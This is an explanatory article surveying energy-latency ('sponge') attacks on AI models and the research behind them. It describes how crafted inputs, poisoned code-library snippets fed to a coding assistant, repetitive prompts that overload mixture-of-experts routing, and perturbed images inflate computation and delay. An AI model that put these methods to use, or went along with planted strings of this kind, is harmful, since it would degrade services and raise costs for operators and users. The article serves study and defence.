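# Attacks that raise the energy cost of AI systems

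## How an AI system uses energy and how an attacker can raise it

An energy-latency attack makes an AI model use more energy or time to process an input, whether or not the model's answer changes. Researchers also call these attacks sponge attacks, slowdown attacks or latency attacks. Security researchers distinguish between damage to the confidentiality of data, the integrity of results and the availability of a service. Research on attacking neural networks has dealt mostly with integrity, for example by altering pictures so that a classifier mislabels them. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) classes energy-latency attacks as attacks on availability that work by increasing the resources that computation uses. An attacker can also raise an AI system's electricity use without manipulating the model, by taking over the machines or accounts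 that run it.

### Energy, power and the cost of a computation

Energy is power multiplied by time. A machine that draws one watt for one second uses one joule, and 3,600 joules make a watt-hour, the unit manufacturers use to rate batteries. *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (2026), a study of AI models on small devices, reports that a model with 12 billion parameters used 943 joules for a single answer. At that rate, a 50 watt-hour battery would be empty after about 190 answers.

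A processor draws static power whenever it is on, plus dynamic power that depends on how much of its circuitry is active. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), which introduced energy-latency attacks on neural networks, gives the total energy as E = (static power + dynamic power) × time. An attacker who can only supply an input can therefore raise energy use by making more of the circuitry active or by making the computation take longer.

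Both depend on the underlying work, which consists of arithmetic operations and memory accesses. In *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026) estimate the energy of a request by multiplying the number of operations by the energy per operation, multiplying the number of bits moved to or from memory by the energy per bit, and adding the two. For the H100, a widely used data-centre graphics processor (GPU), they use 0.52 picojoules per operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit, where a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. At those values, fetching one 16-bit number from memory takes about 187 picojoules, as much as about 360 arithmetic operations. For an earlier generation of chip technology, Shumailov and colleagues also assumed that memory access takes far more energy than arithmetic, with 1,950 picojoules to fetch a 32-bit number and 3.7 to multiply two numbers.

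Most figures of this kind cover only the GPU. According to *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the processors that run AI account for 50 to 70 per cent of a data centre's energy use, so a request uses more energy than the GPU reading shows.

### One request through a language model

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are often parts of words. Software splits the input into tokens before the model processes it. Common words usually take one token, while rare or misspelt words take several. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the sixteen-character word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, and mistyping one letter raises the count to seven without changing the word's length.

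The model then processes all of the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. Prefill produces intermediate results for each token, which the server stores in the key-value (KV) cache so that it does not have to compute them again.

Writing the answer, called decoding, is slower. The model produces one token, appends it to the text, and runs again to produce the next. At each step the GPU loads the model's parameters and the growing KV cache from memory, which takes more time than the arithmetic. Decoding stops when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer, or when the answer reaches the operator's length limit. The number of steps depends on what the model writes, so the request doesn't fix it in advance.

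In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) separately measured the energy used to read a prompt and to generate output on an A100, an older data-centre GPU. They ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the serving program vLLM. Reading a prompt of about 112,000 tokens took 3.54 seconds and 1,005 joules. The power draw was high, at about 284 watts, but brief, and each token took only 0.009 joules. Generating one output token took about 750 times as much energy as reading one input token, and about 850 times as much for short prompts. With less efficient serving software, the ratio fell to between 150 and 230, mainly because reading took much more energy.

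Their tests handled one request at a time, but commercial servers usually process many together in a batch, so each loading of the parameters serves the whole batch. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, describe a batch's energy use as a fixed part plus a constant amount for each step of writing. For a small model answering 16 requests at once, lengthening every answer from 10 to 512 tokens raised the batch's energy use from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. These two readings imply a fixed part of roughly 1,100 joules and a little over 9 joules for each further step. Longer answers therefore use more energy in total, even though the average energy per token falls.

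### Activation sparsity

The energy a neural network uses can vary even when the number of steps does not. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to the result, so some specialised chips skip those multiplications and the memory traffic that goes with them. The share of activations that are zero, called activation sparsity, changes from input to input. An input that leaves few zeros forces such a chip to do nearly all the work it would otherwise skip. Modern language models mostly use smoother functions. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that these functions leave many values close to zero but none exactly zero, so skipping them takes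 additional methods. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary GPU software generally does not skip scattered zeros. Attacks on sparsity therefore work only against hardware and software that exploit it.

### The gap between the average and the worst case

Shumailov and colleagues based their attack on the observation that a network can use very different amounts of time and energy to process two inputs of the same size. The difference comes from optimisation. Engineers save energy by skipping zeros, giving common words short encodings and stopping as soon as an answer is complete. These methods reduce the energy used on typical inputs but not the maximum, so an attacker looks for inputs on which they fail to save energy.

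Providers also rely on averages to set prices. When Shumailov and colleagues wrote, providers could charge per query because they knew the average cost of a query. Language-model services now mostly charge by the token, so whoever pays for the request bears the cost of a long answer. Token charges still track electricity use only loosely because, as Vellaisamy and colleagues point out, a GPU consumes energy for as long as it is occupied, regardless of the number of tokens.

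### The amplification factor

The usual measure of an attack is its amplification factor, the resource use of an attacked request divided by that of a comparable ordinary request, in a stated unit. If the attack alters a particular request, the comparison is with the unaltered version. Otherwise, Gu and colleagues recommend comparing with the median of a set of ordinary requests chosen in advance.

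In *DRAINCODE*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked a coding assistant that looks up snippets in a code library before it completes a programmer's unfinished function. They planted snippets in the library that contained short strings tuned to make the end-of-sequence token less likely. As a worked example, the table gives their averages for DeepSeek-Coder 7B on RepoEval, a set of 373 completion tasks. The last row is the joules divided by the seconds.

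| | Ordinary | Attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | 314 | 1,024 | 3.3 |
| Seconds | 15.3 | 43.0 | 2.8 |
| GPU energy in joules | 3,350 | 8,532 | 2.5 |
| Average power in watts | 220 | 198 | 0.9 |

The attack added 5,182 joules, or 1.4 watt-hours, to the average completion. The share of completions that passed their tests fell only slightly, from 33.1 to 31.9 per cent, so a developer who checked only whether the code worked would have noticed little.

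The same attack thus raises tokens, time and energy by different factors. Energy rose less than time here because average power fell by a tenth while the model was writing the longer answers. In the experiments of Shumailov and colleagues, energy rose more than time. Token counts are an even poorer guide to energy use. In the batch that Vellaisamy and colleagues measured, 51 times as many tokens took 5 times the energy. Chung and colleagues ran Qwen 3 32B on ordinary conversation and then on science problems with its reasoning mode switched on. The science problems took 11 times as many tokens but 23 times the energy. The long reasoning answers filled the GPU's memory with KV cache, so the server could handle only 128 requests at once instead of 512, and each token used more energy. Converting an increase in tokens into an increase in energy requires knowing the model, the hardware and the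 load on the server.

In the Qwen comparison, which involved no attack, a chat answer took 95 joules and a reasoning answer 2,192, so dividing the energy of an attacked reasoning request by that of an ordinary chat request would show a large amplification even if the attack had no effect. Gu and colleagues therefore ask that the ordinary requests match the attacked one in model, settings, hardware, batch size, server load, type of task and ordinary length. They also warn against dividing by a very small baseline, because this can inflate the result. In tests by Wang and colleagues on a second set of tasks, Odex, the same model's ordinary answers averaged 83 tokens and 734 joules. The attacked answers used 8,086 joules, slightly less than those on RepoEval, but the energy factor was 11 instead of 2.5 because the baseline was lower. The attacked RepoEval answers had also reached the operator's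 limit of 1,024 tokens, so a higher limit might have raised the factor, and a lower one would have reduced it.

### Routes of attack and what the attacker knows

Gu and colleagues organise their survey around the distinction between what makes a computation use more energy and how an attacker reaches it. A language model that fails to end its answer uses the same extra energy whatever the cause. An attacker may cause this by typing a crafted prompt. In the coding example, the attacker would publish a poisoned code library on a public platform for developers to download, without ever contacting the victim. Other attackers tamper with the training data or the training process, which is called sponge poisoning when the aim is to raise energy use, or alter a finished model's parameters (its weights). Both kinds of change persist and can raise the energy used to answer ordinary requests.

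An attacker with a stolen machine or account key can raise energy use without making any single request use more energy. The attacker can send as many requests as they like, or run other software, on the victim's hardware or account.

Attacks through the model also differ in how much the attacker must know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to an input will make the model use more energy. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters but can send queries, measure how long the replies take or how much energy they use, and keep the inputs that score highest. Shumailov and colleagues add a blind attacker, who cannot measure anything on the target and has to reuse inputs that worked against another model.

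Attacks are usually weaker when the attacker knows less about the target. When Wang and colleagues built their planted strings on other models and reused them against DeepSeek-Coder, energy rose by 24 to 38 per cent, compared with 155 per cent with full access. They call this setting black-box, though it fits the blind case. Against a second model, CodeQwen, strings built elsewhere made the RepoEval answers about a third longer and slower to produce, but measured energy was 5 to 35 per cent lower than for clean requests. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, where they claim increases of at least 70 per cent in both latency and energy for this setting, so the evidence for longer answers is stronger than the evidence for higher energy use.

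### Ordinary denial of service, and the attacker's motives

An ordinary denial-of-service attack sends more traffic than a network or server can handle, and the defender responds by filtering it, limiting the rate of requests or adding capacity. An energy-latency attack through a model's input instead makes each request take more computation. The request can be of normal size and well formed, so a filter that counts requests or bytes may let it through. *Resource-Intensive Queries*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the American research organisation MITRE, notes that a few demanding queries may be harder to detect and block than a flood of simple ones. The most similar attacks on older software are algorithmic-complexity attacks, in which a short input makes a program take its slowest path. An attacker can also send demanding requests in bulk, which combines an energy-latency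 attack with an ordinary denial-of-service attack.

Some attackers want to disrupt a system, for example by making a service too slow to use or making a vehicle's vision system report an obstacle too late. What matters to them is how many seconds the attack adds and how much delay the system can tolerate, because a delay that still meets the deadline does no harm. Others may want to raise the victim's bill, which depends on tokens or on hours of rented hardware. For attacks meant to drain a battery, the relevant measure is energy in joules. If an attack multiplied the energy per answer by 2.5, a 50 watt-hour battery would supply about 75 answers instead of the 190 it supplies normally.

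The remaining motive is to steal computation. Criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers (cryptojacking) and use stolen credentials or exposed servers to run language models at the victim's expense (LLMjacking). These attackers want the output, and the victim's higher energy use is a by-product. They gain more the longer the victim fails to notice.

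## Sponge examples: inputs built to cost the most

A sponge example is an input designed to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2020 and published the work at a European security conference in 2021. Other researchers had already drained phone batteries and overloaded the power supplies of data centres, but as far as the team knew, nobody had mounted a denial-of-service attack on a neural network itself.

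The team required a sponge text to have as many characters as its ordinary counterpart, and a sponge image to have as many pixels, so any extra energy use comes from the content. They also assumed that the attacker can send unlimited queries and that the machine processes one input at a time.

### What the attacker can change in the energy equation

In the energy equation, E = (static power + dynamic power) × time, the two kinds of power have these components:

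P_static = I_leak × V

P_dynamic = α × C × V² × f

V is the supply voltage. I_leak is the current that leaks through circuits even when they are idle, and it depends on the chip's temperature. The activity factor α is the share of the circuitry that is switching, C is the circuitry's capacitance, and f is the clock frequency.

An attacker who only supplies inputs can influence four of these quantities: temperature, activity, frequency and running time. The chip's power management sets the frequency, and the temperature depends on the workload, so the attacker affects both only indirectly. Sponge examples target activity and running time.

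The indirect effects still appeared in the experiments. Some attacks heated the GPU until it throttled, meaning it slowed down to cool off, and a few crashed its driver software. Throttling lowers the frequency and voltage, but in these tests it lengthened the run so much that total energy rose.

### More tokens and fewer zeros

For language models, the attack mainly increases running time by increasing the number of tokens. Mistyping one letter of "Athazagoraphobia" raised its token count from four to seven. Shumailov and colleagues also kept eight of the letters and put a slash after each, which gave 16 tokens for the same length of 16 characters. The slashes break up every familiar fragment, so each character needs its own token.

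Output length also affected energy use. Each step of a translation used all the input tokens and everything written so far, so an input that split into many tokens and led to a long translation increased both the number of steps and the work per step.

Most image classifiers run a fixed number of steps, because software crops or scales every picture to the same size before the network processes it. The attacker can therefore only try to reduce activation sparsity.

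### How the search works

An attacker rarely knows in advance which inputs will use a lot of energy. Shumailov and colleagues searched for them with a genetic algorithm, a trial-and-error method loosely modelled on breeding. It starts with a pool of random inputs, usually 1,000. The attacker runs each one through the model, records the energy used and keeps the 10 per cent that used the most as parents of the next pool.

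The algorithm produces a new text by joining the left part of one parent to the right part of another (crossover) and then changing some words at random (mutation). For images, it uses a random mask to choose which parent supplies each pixel, then alters some pixels. The new pool goes through the same measurement and selection. In most of the team's tests, the gains levelled off within 100 rounds, and larger pools helped only slightly.

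The algorithm found that slashes worked without being told, but it lost a few characters where two parents were joined, because two letters could end up side by side. Randomly swapping the halves helped a little. With images, changing pixels across the whole picture erased the features that had made the parents use so much energy, so the team altered only 1 per cent of pixels at a time. They also kept at least 20 image classes in the pool to preserve variety.

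The white-box version of the search scores each input by an estimated number of operations, and the black-box version scores it by measured time or energy. Both versions succeeded against an English-French translator. Inputs evolved to take longer on a GPU also used more energy on a simulated chip. Energy readings were steadier than time readings, which varied with the state of the hardware.

For images, a white-box attacker can also calculate how to change each pixel. The team used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to minimise

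−Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l is the list of activations in layer l and ‖a_l‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Making this negative sum smaller makes the activations larger. The method needs inputs that can change gradually, so it suits pixels but not text.

This objective is only a rough proxy for energy. A zero-skipping chip saves energy only on activations that are exactly zero, but the sum can grow either because more activations are non-zero or because a few have become very large. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022), which moves the attack into the model's training, rejects this objective because networks trained with it mostly used no more energy than clean ones.

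### Results on language models

The team measured energy on an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti GPU and an Intel Xeon processor. They also wrote a simulator of a specialised AI chip. The simulator counts operations and memory accesses and converts them into joules, but it doesn't give running times.

The table shows GPU results for the white-box genetic algorithm. CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, and the Winograd task tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to. The other rows are for translation models built for the yearly WMT competition. Input size was 50 for the first two rows and 15 for the translation models.

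| Task | Ordinary text (J) | Random text (J) | Sponge (J) | Energy factor | Time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 3.4 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Winograd | 6.0 | 81.0 | 159.9 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| English-French, WMT14 | 9.5 | 25.8 | 41.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English-German, WMT16 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 238.7 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| English-German, WMT18 | 28.4 | 38.5 | 874.9 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| English-Russian, WMT19 | 33.2 | 91.5 | 876.9 | 26.4 | 22.9 |

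For the WMT18 English-German model, nearly all the extra energy came from the longer running time. Sponges raised that time from 0.27 to 7.25 seconds, a more than 26-fold increase. (The original table labels these figures as milliseconds, but that would mean a power draw above 100 kilowatts from a card limited to 250 watts.) Average power, calculated by dividing energy by time, rose by only about 15 per cent, from about 105 watts for ordinary text to 121 watts for sponges.

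CoLA requires no written answer, so a sponge can only increase the number of input tokens, and energy use roughly doubled. The Winograd task doesn't call for a long answer either, but its energy use rose by a factor of 26.6. Shumailov and colleagues note that results depend on the task and the model but do not explain this difference.

On the simulated chip, WMT18 sponges used 49,618 millijoules with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 30 times the 1,624 ± 353 used for ordinary sentences. The narrow spread suggests that all the sponge translations ran to the same length limit, although the researchers don't say so. If the translations did reach a limit, the factor of 30 partly reflects where it was set. Energy use varied more for the English-French sponges, whose translations may have stopped short of the limit.

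Even without a search, random text used 1.4 to 2.8 times the energy of ordinary text on the translators and 13.5 times on the Winograd task. The researchers compare this to barrage jamming, in which someone blocks a radio receiver by broadcasting noise.

Blind attackers seem to have gained little over sending random text. Shumailov and colleagues developed sponge examples on the WMT16 English-German model, where the inputs multiplied GPU energy by 41 in this run, and then sent them unchanged to three other translators. The sponges multiplied energy by only 2.8 for English-French, 1.8 for the other English-German model and 2.7 for English-Russian. Random text had reached 2.7, 1.4 and 2.8 on the same three. The comparison is approximate because the ordinary baselines differ somewhat between the two experiments.

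The sponges transferred much better between kinds of hardware. On their original model, the same sponges raised energy use by a factor of 34 on the Intel processor and 36 on the simulated chip.

### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Translator, without knowing anything about the model behind it. They used response time to measure how demanding each text was, and ran the genetic algorithm four times in a row, with a pool of 500 texts and 50 rounds per run. Each text was 50 characters long, although the service accepted up to 10,000, and they sent only one at a time.

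All four runs produced texts that took far longer to translate than ordinary text, which averaged 1 millisecond. The slowest sponges took about 6 seconds, 6,000 times as long. Some translations ran to thousands of characters, yet the service still gave them confidence scores above 0.9. Response times fluctuated in a way the team had not seen on their own machines. They suspected that Azure was caching translations, so that a text that was slow the first time came back almost instantly the next.

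The factor of 6,000 is the ratio of the slowest Azure responses to an average of only 1 millisecond. On the team's own GPU, ordinary translations took about 50 to 310 milliseconds. The WMT18 sponges took 7.25 seconds there, longer than the slowest Azure response, yet the factor was only 26.5. Most of the difference between the two factors therefore comes from the baseline. Cached replies might explain the 1-millisecond average, though the researchers do not discuss this.

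Shumailov and colleagues did not measure energy use in the Azure test, but they inferred from their local results that it had probably also risen by a factor in the thousands. That estimate depends on the same baseline, and on hardware they could not observe. The evidence for the delay is much better. Someone with only an ordinary paid account could find 50-character texts that kept the service busy for several seconds.

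To find these inputs, the team sent about 200,000 queries, including tests, and ran the experiment at night to limit its effect on the data centre. They reported the weakness to Microsoft, and the two groups then added sponge examples to MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI.

### Results on image models

The team tested seven image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On the simulated chip, the gradient method raised energy use by 1.2 to 3.6 per cent compared with ordinary photographs. The genetic algorithm was less effective, with a maximum increase of 2.1 per cent. The images it produced for MobileNet, a network designed for phones, took slightly less energy to process than ordinary ones. The team summarises the overall increase as 1 to 3 per cent.

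Even a perfect attack on the image networks would have raised energy use far less than the attacks on language models did. For ordinary photographs, the simulated chip used 71 to 87 per cent as much energy with zero-skipping as without it. Removing every zero would therefore have raised energy use by at most 15 to 41 per cent, depending on the network.

Tests on real hardware provided little confirmation of the effect. GPU energy readings varied by more than 15 per cent, which hid any effect of this size. On an ordinary processor running MobileNet, sponge images used 1.5 per cent more energy, and the team needed at least 100 measurements of each kind of image to establish the difference. The team also reports an increase of over 7 per cent on the simulated chip in the same test. In the main results, the increase for MobileNet was 2.9 per cent compared with ordinary photographs and about 8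 per cent compared with random noise, so the 7 per cent figure may also be a comparison with noise.

Images of random noise took less energy to process than ordinary photographs on all seven networks, although random noise had raised energy use for text. Photographs of some ordinary subjects consistently took more energy than others. On ResNet-18, pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys left the fewest zeros. An attacker could therefore raise energy use a little just by choosing certain photographs.

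### Flat images do as well as optimised ones

Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, studied why some images leave so few zeros. They rebuilt both of the original attacks, ran them on the same seven networks and found that the resulting images consisted largely of evenly coloured areas, as did the ordinary photographs that left the fewest zeros.

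The explanation lies in three operations that these networks apply in sequence. A convolution passes small filters over the image, each of which responds to a particular pattern. A flat area has no pattern, so the responses cluster close to zero. Batch normalisation then shifts and rescales them with values fixed during training, and ReLU sets whatever is still negative to zero. A response x survives if it lies above the threshold

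θ = μ − β√(v + ε)/γ

where μ and v are the mean and variance recorded in training, β and γ are learned values and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the networks they examined, θ was more often negative than positive. A tight cluster around zero then lies entirely above the threshold, and all of it survives. A detailed image produces a wide spread of responses, and many of them fall below.

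If an image raises energy use mainly by being flat, an attacker can find or make one without running a search. Müller and Quiring tried two simpler methods. They picked the 100 photographs with the fewest zero activations from a set of 50,000, and they generated nearly uniform images with slight random variation. The table gives the average share of activations that were not zero after ReLU. A higher share means a chip can skip fewer calculations.

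| Network | Ordinary photos | Genetic algorithm | Gradient method | Selected photos | Nearly uniform images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.710 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.575 | 0.600 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.584 | 0.551 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.581 | 0.576 | 0.551 | 0.578 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.467 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.462 |
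| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.551 | 0.556 | 0.513 | 0.530 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.651 | 0.669 | 0.684 |

Nearly uniform images outperformed the two older, optimised attacks on three of seven networks and came close on three others, but fell further short on DenseNet-201. Each image took less than a second to make, compared with between 23 minutes and more than two hours for the optimised attacks. The effect carried over between networks because they all use the same sequence of operations. An attacker who cannot inspect the target network could therefore use nearly uniform images with little computation.

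Müller and Quiring measured activations rather than energy. In the original study, a rise in this measure from 0.596 to 0.685 on ResNet-18 came with a 3 per cent increase in energy use. At that rate, the nearly uniform images would add about 4 per cent. The attack has become much easier to prepare, but it still adds little to energy use.

Müller and Quiring also suggest why a better search may not help much. No single image can activate all the filters at once, because each responds to a different pattern. The image's influence also fades in the deeper layers, as Shumailov and colleagues had noticed. They do not rule out a stronger attack by other means.

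### The reported failure to reproduce the results

In *The SkipSponge Attack*, te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek (2024) raised energy use by altering a finished model's parameters and compared their attack with sponge poisoning. They left the original sponge examples out of the comparison because the complete code was not public and they had "failed to reproduce the results". They do not say which results they tried to reproduce, how they tried or what numbers they obtained. The failure presumably concerns images, since all their own experiments used image classifiers or networks that generate or reconstruct images.

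Shumailov and colleagues say they released their attack code, sponge examples and the simulator. Te Lintelo and colleagues used the simulator, so the disagreement about availability seems to concern the rest of the code.

Müller and Quiring provide better evidence because they wrote their own version of both attacks and published a comparison with the originals. Averaged over the seven networks, their share of non-zero activations was 0.038 higher than the original for the genetic algorithm and 0.023 lower for the gradient method. They therefore independently reproduced the effect on activations. The evidence for the effect on energy still comes mainly from the simulator, and neither follow-up study tested the much larger results for language models.

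### What still applies to current models

The most relevant finding today is that a short input can trigger a very long output. Gu and colleagues note that this still lets an attacker partly control how much computation a query uses, up to any limit the operator has set.

Splitting words into more input tokens adds less energy by itself than lengthening the output does. At the rates Ruf and Detyniecki measured, going from 4 to 16 input tokens would add about a tenth of a joule, while each extra output token would add nearly 7 joules.

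Shumailov and colleagues described energy use as growing quadratically with the length of inputs and outputs. But according to Gu and colleagues, the KV cache makes the energy needed for each further step grow closer to linearly with the length of the text. An attacker then raises energy use mainly by making the model run more steps.

The exact factors are specific to the systems that Shumailov and colleagues tested in 2020. These were translators and text classifiers, not chat assistants, and they ran one input at a time rather than in batches. The team found that energy and time could differ by up to a factor of 10 even between two similar servers. Their results for random text may not apply to chat assistants either, since an assistant can answer nonsense with a short question.

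The attack on zeros depends on the network as well as the hardware. When te Lintelo and colleagues replaced ReLU with LeakyReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, energy use was already close to the maximum before any attack, so there were almost no savings left to remove. The same is true of most current language models, unless the operator has added other ways of skipping small values.

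It is less clear how many vulnerable chips are in use. According to te Lintelo and colleagues, the zero-skipping designs cited in earlier sponge papers had run only in simulation. Müller and Quiring, however, point to a sparsity-aware AI processor that Samsung designed for its flagship phones. Researchers have also extended the attack to spiking neural networks, which send pulses between units and can save energy when few units are active. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) tests sponge inputs on three such networks and uses the results to estimate energy use on Intel's experimental Loihi chip.

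## Attacks that switch off energy-saving shortcuts

Skipping zeros is one of several shortcuts that let a neural network do less work on typical inputs. Other networks stop computing once their confidence in a prediction is high enough, discard unimportant parts of a picture, or send each token through only a small part of the model. According to Gu and colleagues, these designs replace a fixed amount of work with one that depends on the input and is lower on average.

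The more energy a shortcut saves, the more an attacker can increase energy use by cancelling it. If a shortcut reduces average energy use to a fraction r of what the full network would need, cancelling it multiplies energy use by at most 1/r. Cancelling a shortcut that saves half the energy can double energy use, and cancelling one that saves a fifth can increase it by 25 per cent. This limit is approximate because the shortcut itself takes some computation. Gu and colleagues note that under a sustained attack, a system can use more energy than the same model without the shortcut.

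### Early exits and discarded image patches

A multi-exit network has small classifiers attached at several depths. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers, so easy pictures take less computation than hard ones. DeepSloth, an attack that Hong, Kaya and colleagues published in 2021, slightly alters a picture to push the scores at every exit towards an even spread over all the classes, so that no early classifier reaches the required confidence. The attack removed 90 to 100 per cent of the benefit of early exits. Gu and colleagues put the attacker's computation at only about 2 milliseconds per picture, and note that few other studies report this figure.

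Hong and colleagues also report that latency rose by a factor of 1.5 to 5. They assumed that a small device runs the first layers and a remote server runs the rest. The device can process many ordinary pictures on its own, but for an attacked picture it has to send data to the server, which adds a delay. The increase in latency therefore depends on the network connection as well as the model, and it is a poor measure of energy use.

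Some vision transformers can be attacked in a similar way. They cut a picture into patches, treat each patch as a token, and save computation by dropping tokens that seem unimportant. DeSparsify (2024) alters a picture so that the model keeps tokens it would otherwise drop but still predicts the same class. SlowFormer (2024) uses a small image that an attacker can paste onto any picture. In some cases, a pasted image covering 8 per cent of the picture raised computation to the maximum, which is the amount needed to process every token. Neither attack can therefore make the model do much more work than it would if it dropped no tokens.

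### Expert routing in language models

Many large language models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral-8x7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two per token. The number per token is fixed, so an attacker cannot make the router use more.

The attacker can, however, make the router use the same experts repeatedly. Operators often place experts on different GPUs to run them in parallel. All the GPUs must finish a layer before the next one starts, so the busiest GPU sets the pace. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) overloads some of the GPUs with highly repetitive prompts. The router chooses experts according to each token's internal representation. Repeated tokens have almost the same representation, so they go to the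 same few experts instead of spreading across them as the more varied tokens of natural text do.

Huang and colleagues also derived how uneven the load can become:

maximum imbalance = min(k, E_d) / (k / D)

Here k is the number of experts used per token, E_d is the number of experts on each GPU and D is the number of GPUs. With Mixtral on eight GPUs, each GPU holds one expert. If every token goes to the same two experts, two GPUs do all the expert work, and each does four times as much as it would if the work were spread evenly. Processing the whole prompt slows down by less than a factor of four because other parts of the model are unaffected.

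The team tested 13 models on their own servers and measured the time to the first token, which is how long a user waits before an answer begins. With eight GPUs and a batch made up entirely of attack prompts, the wait grew by a factor of 1.20 to 2.48. Mixtral-8x7B had the largest increase, and its wait still grew by a factor of 1.61 when only half the batch was attack prompts. Spreading a model over more GPUs made the attack stronger. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, the factor rose from 1.22 on eight GPUs to 2.15 on 32.

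Huang and colleagues measured larger effects on commercial services. For Mixtral-8x7B, the average wait rose from 5.3 to 25.8 seconds, a factor of 4.9, with a lower 95 per cent confidence bound of 3.06. In theory, uneven routing can slow Mixtral by a factor of at most 4 for any even split of its eight experts among GPUs. For Kimi-Linear, the factor was about 7 on the commercial service, compared with 1.63 on 32 of the team's own GPUs. Uneven routing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole delay. Queues or caching at the provider may have contributed, and the team could not see the hardware, so their local measurements are better evidence of the attack's own effect.

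None of these figures measures energy. Each token still passes through the same number of experts, so the arithmetic hardly changes. Waiting GPUs draw static power but do little work, so energy use probably rises less than the waiting time does.

### Spiking networks

Spiking networks save energy because a unit that sends no pulse causes no operations in the units connected to it. Ordinary inputs trigger few pulses, so an attacker can add many more.

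In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (July 2026), Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three such networks. The inputs were recordings of individual events, such as a change of brightness at one point in a camera's view. The researchers altered these recordings, either by tailoring the changes to each one or by applying the same pattern, called a mask, to all of them. The table shows how many times more operations the networks performed and what percentage of recordings they classified correctly.

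| Recordings | Operations, tailored | Operations, fixed mask | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, tailored | Accuracy, fixed mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.50 | 1.19 | 98.2 | 97.7 | 90.2 |
| Spoken digits | 1.61 | 1.24 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 65.8 |
| Hand gestures | 2.60 | 1.09 | 86.7 | 85.2 | 81.1 |

The tailored attack works better and is harder to notice, but it is too slow for live use. Finding the best changes to a 1.45-second gesture recording took about four minutes on a data-centre GPU. A fixed mask needs no further computation once it is in place, and an attacker could apply it through a compromised camera driver or a light source in the camera's view. But it causes more errors, which makes it easier to detect.

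Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimated energy use by multiplying the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, a published value for Intel's Loihi chip. By this estimate, the fixed mask adds 0.8 millijoules per gesture. A device that classifies one gesture per second would use about 7 extra watt-hours a year, a seventh of the capacity of a 50 watt-hour battery. The estimate leaves out static power and the energy for updating each unit, so the percentage increase in energy use on a real chip would be smaller than the percentage increase in operations.

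### Phantom objects in object detectors

An object detector marks each object in a picture with a box. It first produces many overlapping candidate boxes, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. This step drops candidates with low confidence, sorts the rest and compares them in pairs. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a pair's overlap exceeds a threshold, the detector keeps only the more confident box.

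Comparing N boxes takes up to N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, so ten times as many boxes can require about a hundred times as many comparisons. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes running time as growing quadratically once the number of boxes passes a certain threshold. In the implementation it examines, the GPU calculates the overlaps and the main processor removes the boxes, so data also has to move between the two.

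The detector normally saves work by discarding most candidates before it compares them. An attacker can prevent this by altering the picture so that the detector assigns high confidence to thousands of objects that don't exist. Phantom Sponges, which Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues published in 2023, does this with a single pattern that works on many pictures and preserves the detections of real objects. In *Beyond PhantomSponges*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues developed a stronger version that makes the phantom boxes overlap less, so that fewer are removed as duplicates. Gu and colleagues report that it increased the time for duplicate removal, which is only one step of the detector's work, by up to 550 per cent on a small detector.

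*Overload* (2023) gives times for the whole detector on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices. The tests used two small versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. Ordinary pictures typically took 16.4 and 11.5 milliseconds, and attacked pictures took about 13 and 11 times as long, respectively. For the larger version, more than 90 per cent of attacked pictures produced over 20,000 phantom objects, close to the maximum of 25,200 candidates that the detector could output in this set-up.

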